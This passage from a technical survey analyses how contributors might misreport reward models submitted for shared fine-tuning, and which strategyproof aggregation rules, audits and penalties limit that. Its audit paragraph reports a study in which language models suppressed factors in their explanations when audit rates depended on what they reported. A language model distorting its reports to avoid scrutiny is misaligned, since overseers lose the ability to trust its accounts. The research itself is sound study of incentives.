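Suppose the cost is $c$ times the sum of the squared changes to the scores. The earlier derivative gives the marginal gain from changing one score, and setting it equal to the marginal cost yields

$$\tilde r_i(z) - r_i(z) = \frac{\pi(z)\,\big(r_i(z) - v_i\big)}{2c\beta}$$

for every score that does not hit a limit, with $\pi$ and $v_i$ taken from the resulting model. The distortion is largest for responses that the model gives often and that the contributor likes much more or much less than average. A weaker drift penalty makes it larger.

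In the example of the two hospitals, where the cancer hospital's true scores are (1, 0.8, 0.3) and the trauma hospital is honest, even a small cost changes the best misreport a good deal:

| Cost weight $c$ | Cancer hospital submits | Cancer hospital's value, before costs | Trauma hospital's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.868 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.40, 0) | 0.848 | 0.551 |
| 1 | (1, 0.83, 0.19) | 0.786 | 0.743 |
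| Honest submission | (1, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.754 | 0.754 |

At $c = 1$ the hospital still lowers its worst score, but it now slightly overstates its liking for the compromise answer instead of understating it.

The shifted cutoff does not carry over to contributors. A school can raise its cutoff for all applicants because they all want the same thing, whereas contributors want to change the model in different ways. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to this situation by letting people prefer either outcome, with different strengths. If a given change of features costs the same from any starting point, learning a linear rule takes no more data than in ordinary learning, up to the standard bound. But finding the linear rule that makes the fewest mistakes on that data becomes NP-hard for general preferences.

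In the standard model, each applicant also gets a separate decision, and one applicant's gaming doesn't affect the others. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) drops part of this assumption. In its model, gaming by one applicant raises the risks or costs that others face, for example because many inflated credit scores lead a bank to tighten its checks. The paper proves that there is exactly one equilibrium if costs are squared and any two applicants harm each other equally. However, the decision about each applicant still depends only on that applicant's features, whereas contributors all receive the same model, so one contributor's misreport changes the outcome for everyone. The assumption of equal harm is also doubtful for contributors, since a large group's exaggeration moves the model further than a small group's.

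The missing true label is the hardest difference to overcome. The school can eventually see which students do well, and all the learning guarantees above rely on such labels. An operator has only the submission, which may be false. The theory can therefore help an operator predict how a contributor with given preferences and costs would distort its scores, but the guarantees of a nearly optimal rule do not apply.

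### An average of two reports

The effect of costs is easy to calculate under a simpler rule, in which two parties each report a number between 0 and 1 and the outcome is the average. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and that party's ideal. In this example, one party's ideal is 0.4 and the other party reports 0.9.

If the first party is honest, the outcome is 0.65. To bring the outcome down to 0.4 it would have to report $-0.1$, which the rules forbid, so with free misreporting it reports 0 and gets 0.45. Now let misreporting cost $c$ times the squared distance from the truth. The party chooses its report $a$ to minimize

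$$\left(\frac{a + 0.9}{2} - 0.4\right)^2 + c\,(a - 0.4)^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = 0.4 - \frac{0.5}{1 + 4c}.$$

| | Report | Outcome | Loss from the outcome | Cost of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free misreporting | 0 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| $c = 0.25$ | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| $c = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Honesty | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.0625 | 0 |

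For $c$ below 1/16, the formula gives a negative number, so the party still reports 0 and the cost has no effect. Above that point, the distortion shrinks steadily as $c$ rises but never disappears, because with a squared cost, a small first step away from the truth adds almost no cost but still brings a gain. Reducing the distortion to 0.01 takes a $c$ of about 12.

Other kinds of cost give different results. If every unit of distortion costs the same amount $k$, honesty is the party's best choice once $k$ reaches 0.25, the marginal gain from distortion at the truthful report. If any misreport, however small, brings a fixed fine, the party compares the fine with its whole gain from misreporting, $0.0625 - 0.0025 = 0.06$. An expected fine above 0.06 keeps it honest, and under a smaller one it still reports 0. Podimata's survey covers both common cost functions in strategic classification,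 a constant times the distance moved and the separable costs of Hardt and colleagues. An operator designing a penalty should prefer one that is noticeable for small distortions, provided the operator can tell small distortions from training noise.

### Where the costs could come from

Fine-tuning itself doesn't make a false score more costly to submit than a true one, so the operator usually has to create the cost. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) let the system choose the cost together with the rule, subject to a penalty for changing the cost. Their example is a bank that screens loan applicants and also issues credit cards, so it has some control over how expensive it is for an applicant to hold several cards.

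The operator could audit submissions and penalize contributors whose reward models are found to be false. The expected penalty for a misreport is then the chance of detection times the size of the penalty, and contributors will look for misreports that make an audit less likely. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested this on language models that chose between truthful and distorted reports of the factors behind an answer. When the models could see the payoff of each report, they overwhelmingly suppressed factors if the audit rate was proportional to what they reported, and overwhelmingly told the truth if the audit rate did not depend on the report. In 600 simulated cases, a minimum audit rate of 10%, regardless of the report, was enough to produce truthful reports 98.4% of the time. By analogy, if an operator audited only extreme-looking scores, contributors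 would learn to put their distortions elsewhere, and some random audits would reduce this problem.

If contributors had to supply supporting comparisons, those who wanted to distort their scores would have to falsify data too. To report a true score gap of 1 between two responses as a gap of 3, a contributor would have to reverse about 22 labels in every 100, raising the better response's share of wins from 73% to 95%. Changing labels carries little risk unless somebody may repeat the comparisons, so this requirement works mainly in combination with audits. It also removes some of the privacy that made submitting a reward model attractive.

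The cost of retraining is a weaker deterrent. A contributor that trains a second reward model on altered data has to pay for the computation, but it can avoid retraining by multiplying its scores or cutting off the low ones with a line of code. Even where retraining is necessary, its cost hardly depends on the size of the distortion, so, like the fixed fine, it deters only contributors with little to gain.

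A contributor's own use of its reward model could deter distortion more effectively. Suppose the operator uses each submitted reward model to choose among several draft answers for that contributor's staff. If the cancer hospital has submitted (1, 0, 0) and only a medium and a brief draft are available, its reward model scores both 0. A random choice gives the hospital 0.55 on average instead of 0.8. But choosing the highest-scoring draft uses only the order of the scores, and the misreport (1, 0.40, 0) preserves that order, so the hospital could exaggerate in this way without getting worse drafts. It could also keep an honest copy of its reward model and choose the drafts itself, unless the operator controls that step.

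### Publishing or hiding the rule

An operator might try to discourage misreports by keeping the aggregation rule secret. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is unreliable, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. They also note that regulators sometimes require openness, but accept that some applications may not work without secrecy.

Hiding a rule can also hurt the party that hides it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the increase in prediction error when people have to guess the rule instead of reading it. On 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, the increase was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. The lender had tuned its rule to applicants who knew exactly how much to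 change, so applicants who guessed the cutoff slightly wrong fell short of it, including creditworthy ones. Hiding the rule can also reduce error, since wrong guesses sometimes cancel the rule's own mistakes.

Secrecy can also do damage over many rounds. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many mistakes as with a published rule, where $\gamma$ measures how slowly people forget old rules. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that is ten times as many. In other cases, the factor is the number of different feature sets that people can disguise as the same one.

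*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for some secrecy. In its model, the decision-maker can narrow down the possible rules without revealing the exact one. In one example, two thirds of applicants are of a qualified type, and the rest are of an unqualified type that can imitate the first at a cost of 3/4. Acceptance is worth 1. If applicants know the rule, the unqualified ones imitate and get in, so only two thirds of the decisions are correct. If applicants know only that the rule is either the true one or its opposite, and think both equally likely, imitation no longer improves their chances, so nobody imitates and every decision is correct.

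These findings apply only partly to submitted reward models. The price of opacity arises when a decision-maker has adjusted its rule to an expected response. An operator that simply adds up scores has made no such adjustment, so secrecy harms it less. Secrecy also protects it less, because the simplest misreports, such as multiplying all scores, benefit the contributor whatever the hidden weights are. If the operator has chosen a strategyproof rule, contributors need to see it to know that honesty is their best choice.

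The operator can publish the rule and still keep the submissions confidential. In the averaging example with $c = 0.25$, a party that wrongly expects the other to report 0.5 reports 0.35 instead of 0.15, and the outcome is 0.625 instead of 0.525. If it expects 1, it reports 0.10, which is a larger distortion than reporting 0.15. With squared losses, and as long as the report stays within the limits, only the average of what the party expects matters, so uncertainty alone makes no difference here. Confidential submissions therefore reduce distortion only if contributors underestimate how far apart they are. Confidentiality does make more elaborate misreports, such as subtracting another group's scores, riskier.

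People may not understand a rule's incentives just from reading the rule. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, language models chose the truthful report much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from only a description of the audit policy. An operator that relies on costs to deter misreports should probably tell contributors what a typical misreport would cost them.

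### Learning unknown costs from behavior

All these predictions depend on the cost of distortion, which the operator may not know. According to Podimata's survey, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) showed that a decision-maker who commits to one assumed cost gets no useful guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right. Levanon and Rosenfeld suggest choosing a range of plausible costs and training the rule that does best under the worst cost in that range. An operator could set a penalty the same way, by assuming the lowest distortion cost it considers realistic.

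A decision-maker can also learn from how people respond to its rules. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017), it publishes a new linear rule in every round and observes only the altered features and, afterwards, the true label. It doesn't know the true features or the costs of altering them, which can differ from person to person. Its average loss still approaches that of the best fixed rule, given how people would have responded to that rule. The proof requires a convex cost that depends only on the size and direction of the change, and doubling a change must more than double its cost. Squared distance meets these conditions, but a constant cost per unit, which could make the party in the averaging example fully honest, does not.

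An operator lacks the true labels that this method uses, but it may be able to learn something from how a submission reacts to other submissions. Suppose the first party in the averaging example reports 0.15. It could be an honest party with an ideal of 0.15, or one with an ideal of 0.4 and $c = 0.25$. If the other report then drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the honest party's report stays at 0.15, while the strategic party's rises to 0.25. In general, the strategic party's report moves by $-1/(1+4c)$ for each unit that the other report changes. The size of the reaction therefore reveals $c$, and with $c$ the operator can calculate the ideal:

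$$\text{ideal} = \frac{(0.5 + 2c)\,a + 0.5\,b}{1 + 2c},$$

where $b$ is the other party's report. With $c = 0.25$, $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.9$, this gives 0.4.

This calculation comes from a toy example and works only if the first party knows the other report, keeps the same ideal, has squared costs and responds to the plain average. The party would stop responding to the plain average once it realized that the operator was going to correct its report. Reports at the limit also give very little information about the ideal. For example, if misreporting is free and the other party reports 0.9, every ideal from 0 to 0.45 leads to a report of 0.

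People also miscalculate. Podimata describes work by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) showing that standard strategic-classification methods are brittle when people depart even slightly from the best response. An estimate of $c$ from a few submissions would have the same weakness.

### The burden on honest contributors

Making a rule harder to game can hurt people who never meant to game it. In the school example, raising the cutoff to 70 kept out unqualified students, but a qualified student with a true score of 55 now has to spend 1.5 on test tricks to get in. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs among qualified people the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule that is more accurate when people game it than the rule that would be best without gaming also imposes a higher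 social burden.

The burden can also be unequal. If two groups have the same qualifications but every change costs one group $\kappa$ times as much, the gap between their burdens is $\kappa - 1$ times the other group's burden, so it grows as the cutoff rises. In the school example, students with double the cost can add only 10 points, so the school would reject those with true scores between 50 and 60, though it wants to admit them. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so under a simple cost model a stricter cutoff widened the gap in burden between them.

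A similar problem would arise with reward models. A large hospital can afford to collect thousands of supporting comparisons, while a small clinic with equally honest scores might have to drop out. Correcting for presumed exaggeration can be worse. If the operator treats a report of 0.15 as an exaggerated 0.4, an honest party with an ideal of 0.15 gets an outcome of 0.65 instead of 0.525, and has a reason to exaggerate next time. Unequal costs also favor the contributor with the lower cost of distortion. With the same ideal of 0.4 and the same opponent, a party with $c = 0.25$ pulls the outcome down to 0.525, while one with $c = 1$ pulls it down only to 0.60.

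Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against the burden instead of always choosing the most gaming-resistant rule. Levanon and Rosenfeld found in experiments that adding people's interests to the training objective could considerably reduce harm to them with only a small loss of accuracy. An operator can make a similar trade by setting penalties below the level that would stop all distortion, and by paying for the audits and comparisons itself so small contributors do not have to.

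## Choosing an aggregation rule that needs no payments

Audits and penalties work only if the operator has estimated the contributors' costs correctly. A strategyproof aggregation rule makes audits and penalties unnecessary, and several such rules also need no payments. Each of these payment-free rules discards part of what contributors submit, and some work only for certain kinds of preferences.

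### Why honesty can cost most of the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof rule for $k$ contributors has a worst case in which it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare (Theorem 3.5 and Corollary 3.6). With ten contributors, a strategyproof rule might deliver only a tenth of the welfare the operator could achieve if it knew everyone's true preferences. The limit holds even if the operator learns every reported score exactly, so more data would not help, and the limit also applies to submitted reward models.

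The proof treats fine-tuning as an election. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a result about rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

Take any strategyproof rule for reward models that always selects a single response, and suppose each contributor scores its first choice 1, its second choice $1-\delta$ for some tiny $\delta$, and everything else close to 0. These scores preserve the contributors' rankings, so the rule acts as a strategyproof election. If all contributors have the same ranking, a rule with good welfare has to select their first or second choice, because the other responses are worth almost nothing. With four or more responses, at least three can therefore win,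 so the rule must be a dictatorship. A dictatorship does badly when the dictator slightly prefers $a$ to $b$ while everyone else puts $b$ first and $a$ last. The rule selects $a$, which is worth 1 in total, although $b$ is worth almost 1 to each of the $k$ contributors.

A language model can also answer at random, so the proof has to cover lotteries. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof voting rule that uses chance is a lottery over two kinds of simpler rules. In one kind, a single voter's ranking determines the outcome. The other kind, called a duple, chooses only between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each of $k$ contributors a private favorite that nobody else values and a shared second choice worth $1-\delta$ to each of them. The shared choice is worth almost $k$ in total, and each favorite only about 1. If one contributor dictates the outcome, it picks its own favorite.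 If there are many possible compromises, most duples will exclude the right one.

This last step needs correcting because it treats every single-voter rule as a dictatorship. An operator could pick a contributor at random and toss a coin between its top two responses. Contributors do best by reporting honestly under that rule, which selects the compromise half the time in the example. The limit applies again if each contributor has a hundred private favorites, all worth nearly 1, and ranks the compromise just below them. A strategyproof single-voter rule that treats all responses alike cannot give a lower-ranked response more probability than a higher-ranked one, so the compromise gets less than 1%. Rules that use both chance and strength of preference are harder to characterize, and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a full characterization as a long-standing open problem.

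If scores are never negative, an operator can guarantee the $1/k$ by picking a contributor at random and giving everyone that contributor's favorite response. Each contributor then gets its best outcome with probability $1/k$. In the two-hospital example, this rule gives the detailed answer half the time and the brief answer half the time, so each hospital's expected score is 0.65. That is lower than the 0.8 each would get from the medium answer and the 0.7 each would get from the unmodified reference model.

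The proof relies on contributors being able to score every response independently, which a general reward model allows. To do better, the operator has to restrict either the preferences or the outcomes.

### Taking the median

Suppose three contributors differ only in the weight they give to one feature of a response, such as its level of detail. Their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.53. If the third contributor reports 3.0 instead of 0.9, the mean rises to 1.23 but the median stays at 0.5. The third contributor can move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move the median further from their true weight of 0.9.

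Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) defines preferences as single-peaked if each party has an ideal point and, whenever $X$ lies between that point and $Y$, likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$.

When the number of reports is even, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports can let a party gain by misreporting. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two parties with ideals of 0 and 1. If the second party reports truthfully, the first can report $-1$ and bring the outcome to exactly 0. Moulin's remedy is to add a fixed report that belongs to no party, which makes the total odd.

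The two hospitals can use this remedy because they agree on how to order the answers by detail and both have single-peaked preferences. The cancer hospital names the detailed answer as its ideal, and the trauma hospital names the brief one. If the operator adds a fixed report for the medium answer, the median is the medium answer and each hospital gets 0.8. Neither can do better by lying. Adding up honest scores gave each hospital less, 0.754, but kept the model closer to the reference. Net welfare was therefore higher under that rule, at 1.454 compared with 1.380 under the median.

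In that example, the operator takes the median of the contributors' preferred outcomes. Taking the median of their weights is riskier, because a contributor rarely wants the merged weight to equal its own. If its score rises steadily with detail, it wants as much detail as possible, whether its weight is 0.5 or 0.9. Under a drift penalty, a higher merged weight produces more detail, so the contributor with a weight of 0.5 gains by reporting 3.0, which raises the median to 0.9.

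Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the drift penalty and assuming that the achievable feature levels form a box, so the operator can set each feature anywhere between a lower and an upper limit, independently of the others. Given the merged weights, the best model then sets every feature with a positive weight to its upper limit and every feature with a negative weight to its lower limit. Only the sign of each median matters. If a contributor wants more of a feature and the median is positive, it already has what it wants. If the median is negative, raising its report doesn't move the median, because its honest report was already above it. Honesty is therefore best on each feature, and because the features can be set independently, it is also best overall. This argument requires exact weights. When the operator has to estimate them from comparisons, errors can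 flip a sign, and the paper's median algorithm is only approximately strategyproof.

The classical theory makes a similar assumption. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), Barberà and colleagues extended single-peaked preferences to several dimensions in 1993 by placing the alternatives on a grid and requiring every grid point to be available. In one of the survey's examples, removing a single alternative destroys the property.

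Probabilities do not form a box, since they have to add up to 1. Suppose three contributors want the models $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, where each number is the probability of one response. The median of every coordinate is 0, and no model gives all three responses with probability 0. The operator might instead take the median score of each response and select the response with the highest median, but contributors can manipulate that rule too:

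| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Contributor 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Contributor 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With honest scores, the rule selects $b$. If contributor 1 lowers its score for $b$ to 0, the median for $b$ falls to 0.4 and the rule selects $a$. Contributor 1 then gets a value of 1 instead of 0.7, but the total true value falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

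The median would work better for contributors with a different kind of preference. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* mentions a strategyproof rule for dividing a budget among projects when each voter has an ideal division and judges other divisions by their total absolute difference from it. The rule chooses the division that voters like best overall. A contributor that wanted a particular mix of viewpoints in the model's answers might have preferences like these, but one that maximizes an expected score does not, since it wants its favorite response 100% of the time.

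Even in a box, the median can give too little weight to a minority's strong preferences. If 30% of contributors give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 70% give it $-0.1$, the average weight is 0.23 but the median is $-0.1$, so the operator reduces the feature when increasing it would raise social welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the welfare loss shrinks as the number of contributors grows, but their result requires the average and the median to agree in a large population, as they do when preferences are symmetric.

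El-Mhamdi and colleagues examine the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all reports and does not treat each coordinate separately. Each party in effect pulls on the outcome with the same force, however extreme its report, so a minority cannot move the outcome wherever it likes, as a single party can with an average. A party can still gain by changing the direction of its pull. In a simple example, an honest party ends up about 15% further from its target than it would by lying, and in other cases the advantage of lying has no upper limit. The best lies exaggerate the dimension on which the other parties already disagree most. If everyone did this, the reports would end up ignoring almost every other dimension. The results assume that parties submit vectors and want the outcome close to their own targets, and the paper does not cover submitted reward models.

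### Averaging models instead of scores

An operator can also stop exaggeration by giving each contributor a fixed share of the final model. The operator sets a drift budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference model it will accept. For each contributor, it computes the model with the highest expected score within that budget. It then answers each prompt using contributor $i$'s model with fixed probability $\lambda_i$. A contributor's submission affects only its own share, and submitting honestly gets the contributor the best model for that share. Multiplying all its scores by ten doesn't change that model, because the drift budget stays the same.

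Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, prove that a fixed weighted average of the parties' ideal points is strategyproof when preferences are linear in the outcome. A contributor's expected score is linear in the response probabilities, so this result applies to any reward model.

Chen and Wang's main theorem covers rules that may choose only outcomes on the boundary of a region, where the region has two or more dimensions and its boundary has no straight stretches. Any such rule that is deterministic, strategyproof, and respects unanimous agreement must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed party always gets its ideal point. With at least three responses, the models within a small enough drift budget form such a region. An operator that maximizes the total score within the budget always chooses a model on the boundary, so dictatorship is the only strategyproof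 variant of that approach. The theorem does not apply to the average, which lies inside the region whenever contributors want different models.

But the average can be a poor compromise. Suppose the two hospitals' operator sets the drift budget to the drift that honest scores produced before. The cancer hospital's best model within the budget gives the detailed, medium and brief answers 62%, 32% and 6% of the time, and the trauma hospital's gives them 6%, 32% and 62% of the time. With equal shares, the average is 34%, 32% and 34%. Each hospital gets 0.698, no more than it would from the unmodified reference model. The medium answer is neither hospital's favorite, so the average doesn't reflect that both hospitals like it.

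### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that faces a known mix of questions, each a choice between two responses. Write $\alpha_z$ for the difference between the features of the two responses to question $z$, and $\theta_n$ for contributor $n$'s weights on the features. The contributor's score gap on the question is then $\alpha_z^\top \theta_n$. The authors summarize a model with parameters $\theta$ by its impact vector,

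$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta) - \tfrac12\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$ is the probability that the model picks the first response. The vector records how much more of each feature the model delivers, on average, than a coin toss would. Suppose half of all questions offer two responses that differ by one unit of detail, the other half offer responses with equal detail, and the model picks the more detailed response 80% of the time. Its impact on detail is $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.15$. A contributor with a weight of 2 on detail gains $2 \times 0.15 = 0.30$ from this, compared with tossing a coin.

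A contributor's gain from the whole model is $\theta_n^\top \psi$, which is linear in the impact vector $\psi$. The achievable impact vectors form a convex set, so the operator can treat aggregation as choosing a point in that set and then find the model that produces it.

Their Lemma 2 shows that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is equivalent to offering each contributor a menu of possible impacts that depends only on what the others submit, then delivering the item that the contributor likes best according to its own report. Under such a rule, lying can only get the contributor another item from the same menu, and honesty already gets it the best one. Conversely, under any strategyproof rule, the outcomes that a contributor could bring about by changing its submission form such a menu.

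Adding up scores fails this test. In the hospital example, the cancer hospital gets 0.754 by reporting honestly, although its menu contains a model worth 0.868 to it.

Theorem 2 describes a family of rules that pass the test. The operator reduces each contributor's gap on a question to its sign, which records only which response the contributor prefers. The operator then treats the signs as votes and combines them separately for each question. It may use a simple majority, require two thirds to overturn a default, or choose each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes. An extra vote for a response must never make that response less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the question. As with pooled labels from fully decisive people, an honest vote is then best for the contributor on every question, and therefore best over all the questions together.

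Voting ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which stops exaggeration but lowers total welfare when a few contributors care much more than the rest. Suppose two contributors prefer response $a$ by 0.1 each and a third prefers $b$ by 0.9. Adding up the scores favors $b$ by 0.7, but a majority vote selects $a$, which leaves the contributors 0.35 worse off in total than a coin toss would. If the model instead chooses each response in proportion to its votes, it picks $a$ two thirds of the time, and the total loss relative to a coin toss falls to about 0.12.

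The proof of Theorem 2 covers only choices between two fixed responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers already replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before training a reward model. The trained model then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. With three or more responses, that rule selects a single winner, so it falls under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and contributors can manipulate it. An operator could stay within Theorem 2 by using contributors' votes only to choose between two answers the reference model drafts for each prompt, so that no submission affects which drafts appear.

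### Random dictatorship in a single model

If each contributor's share of the vote is the same on every question, following the vote shares is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which the operator picks one contributor at random, with fixed probabilities, and does what that contributor wants. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) summarizes Gibbard's theorem that random dictatorships are the only randomized voting rules that are both strategyproof and efficient. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that this theorem assumes voters may have any preferences. When preferences are linear in known features, the theorem does not rule out other rules, such as a majority vote on each question.

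Theorem 3 establishes that the operator can replace separate models for each contributor with a single model that gives every contributor the same expected value as before. The operator finds each contributor's ideal impact, averages them using the fixed probabilities, and solves for the parameters that produce the average. For example, if two contributors disagree on a single question and have shares of 70% and 30%, the operator needs a model that picks the first contributor's choice 70% of the time, which requires a score gap of about 0.85. If the average lies at the edge of the achievable set, as it does when all contributors have the same ideal, a single model can get arbitrarily close to it but not reach it.

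The operator has to fix the shares before it sees any submissions, including claimed group sizes.

Proposition 3 shows that a random dictatorship can lose nearly all the welfare, even with only two contributors. This is worse than the $1/k$ guarantee because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure gains relative to a coin toss, so one contributor's value can be negative and cancel out another's. The bad cases occur when contributors disagree strongly about one feature but share a weak interest in another. Suppose one contributor gives feature X a weight of 9, nine others give it $-1$, and all ten give feature Y a weight of 0.1. The weights on X cancel, so the model with the highest social welfare affects only Y. But each contributor's ideal model affects X almost exclusively. If the achievable impacts on X and Y form a circle, so that more of one means less of the other, an equal random dictatorship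 gets about 9% of the best welfare. With a weight of 0.01 on Y, it gets less than 1%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues then measured the loss on choices that real people had made in four areas. They fitted a set of linear weights to each person's choices and compared an equal random dictatorship with the model that maximizes social welfare:

| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
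| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which language-model response is better (2,387 annotators) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Which organization should receive donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The majority margin is the share of people who favor the more popular option minus the share who favor the less popular one, averaged over questions. A margin of 0.60 means an average split of 80 to 20. The loss shrinks as people agree more, and none of the four datasets comes close to the worst case. For kidneys and food, people mostly disagreed about how much a feature matters, not about whether it is good or bad.

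These figures are encouraging for operators, but they describe individuals, not groups that submit reward models, and the food study had only 19 participants. Organizations with opposed interests might disagree more sharply than paid annotators do. The averages also don't show that some annotators of language-model responses did worse than they would have with a coin toss. The same happened under the model that maximizes social welfare, and at high choice precision the random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly in all four datasets.

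### Protecting the worst-off contributor

An operator that wants to protect the contributors who do worst might maximize the value of the worst-off contributor, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but contributors can manipulate that rule even when the operator normalizes their scores. Suppose the hospitals' operator uses the rule without a drift penalty and may mix answers freely. If both hospitals submit honestly, the operator always gives the medium answer, which is worth 0.8 to each. If the cancer hospital submits (1, 0.7, 0.3), it appears worse off than the trauma hospital, so the operator gives the detailed answer 12.5% of the time. This raises the cancer hospital's true value to 0.825 and lowers the trauma hospital's to 0.738. Normalization doesn't change this result, because the misreport has the same highest and lowest scores as the truth.

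Guaranteeing each contributor a minimum value creates the same incentive. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the best model under such a guarantee maximizes a weighted sum of scores, with extra weight for contributors who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

Payments do not make every objective compatible with truthful reporting. According to *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013), Roberts' theorem implies that, if preferences can take any form, then even with payments, the only objective a rule can maximize exactly while keeping everyone truthful is a weighted sum of the parties' values. An operator committed to protecting the worst-off contributor therefore has to accept some manipulation, restrict the preferences it allows, or settle for approximate protection.

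### Matching the rule to the preferences

| Rule | When it is strategyproof | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Median of preferred outcomes | Outcomes lie on one scale and preferences are single-peaked | How strongly contributors feel |
| Median of each feature's weight | Scores are linear in known features, feature levels form a box, and there is no drift penalty | Minorities with strong preferences |
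| Vote on each question | The model only chooses between two fixed responses | Minorities with strong preferences |
| Fixed average of contributors' best models | The operator fixes the shares and the drift budget in advance | Compromises that are nobody's favorite |

An operator setting one adjustable property, such as how cautious the model should be, should consider the median of preferred outcomes first. It is the only rule in the table that produced the hospitals' compromise. When the model only has to choose between two drafts, voting works well. A majority vote suits cases where contributors care roughly equally about the choice, and vote shares are safer when some may care far more than others. For open-ended answers, the fixed average requires the fewest assumptions, but it does badly when the contributors' favorites are far apart.

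Before adopting a strategyproof rule, an operator should compare the welfare lost under that rule with the welfare that misreporting would lose. In the hospital example, each hospital gets 0.698 under the fixed average. Under adding up the scores, each gets 0.798 in the equilibrium where both misreport, but only 0.651 if both submit their most aggressive misreports. The majority margin is a rough guide to how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose. An operator can estimate the margin by running the submitted reward models on sample pairs of responses and counting which response each model prefers. In the four datasets, the random dictatorship lost about a quarter of the welfare or less when the margin was at least 0.60, but four datasets are too few to treat 0.60 as a threshold.

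Linearity is the hardest condition for submitted reward models to meet. The median of weights and Theorem 3, which fits a random dictatorship into one set of parameters, both require it. Voting on each question depends only on which response each contributor prefers, so it requires linearity only if a single linear model has to carry out all the decisions.

A linear reward model can express far fewer preferences than a general one. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses with feature values 0, 1 and 2. A linear score can produce only two of the six possible rankings, because it must either rise or fall as the feature value increases. Most rankings become impossible once the number of responses exceeds the number of features by more than one. If length is the only feature in the hospital example,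 and the three answers are equally spaced in length, a linear score has to put the medium answer halfway between the other two, at 0.65 instead of 0.8. The totals for all three answers are then equal, so the compromise is lost before aggregation, whichever rule is used.

Adding the square of the length as a second feature would fix this example, because the model has to be linear only in its chosen features, not in the raw properties of a response. But more features require more data. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features, predictions of held-out choices clearly improved only in the kidney dataset, where each person had answered hundreds of questions. For language-model responses, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.3%, but the predicted probabilities became less reliable. Using the linear model when preferences were quadratic would have reduced social welfare by at most 4% in each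 of the four datasets.

Reward models that contributors train separately do not share a set of features, even if each ends in a linear layer, so the operator would have to supply one frozen network that turns responses into features and ask each contributor to submit only its weights on them. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that their guarantees are exact if the shared model also keeps these features fixed and fine-tuning changes only a linear layer on top. If fine-tuning changes the features, or if the features leave out something contributors care about, the guarantees hold only for the linear approximation of each contributor's preferences.

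## Charging contributors so that honest submission pays

An operator that can charge contributors money does not have to discard any of what they submit. It can still add up the scores and set the payments so that contributors gain nothing by misreporting.

### Paying for the loss caused to others

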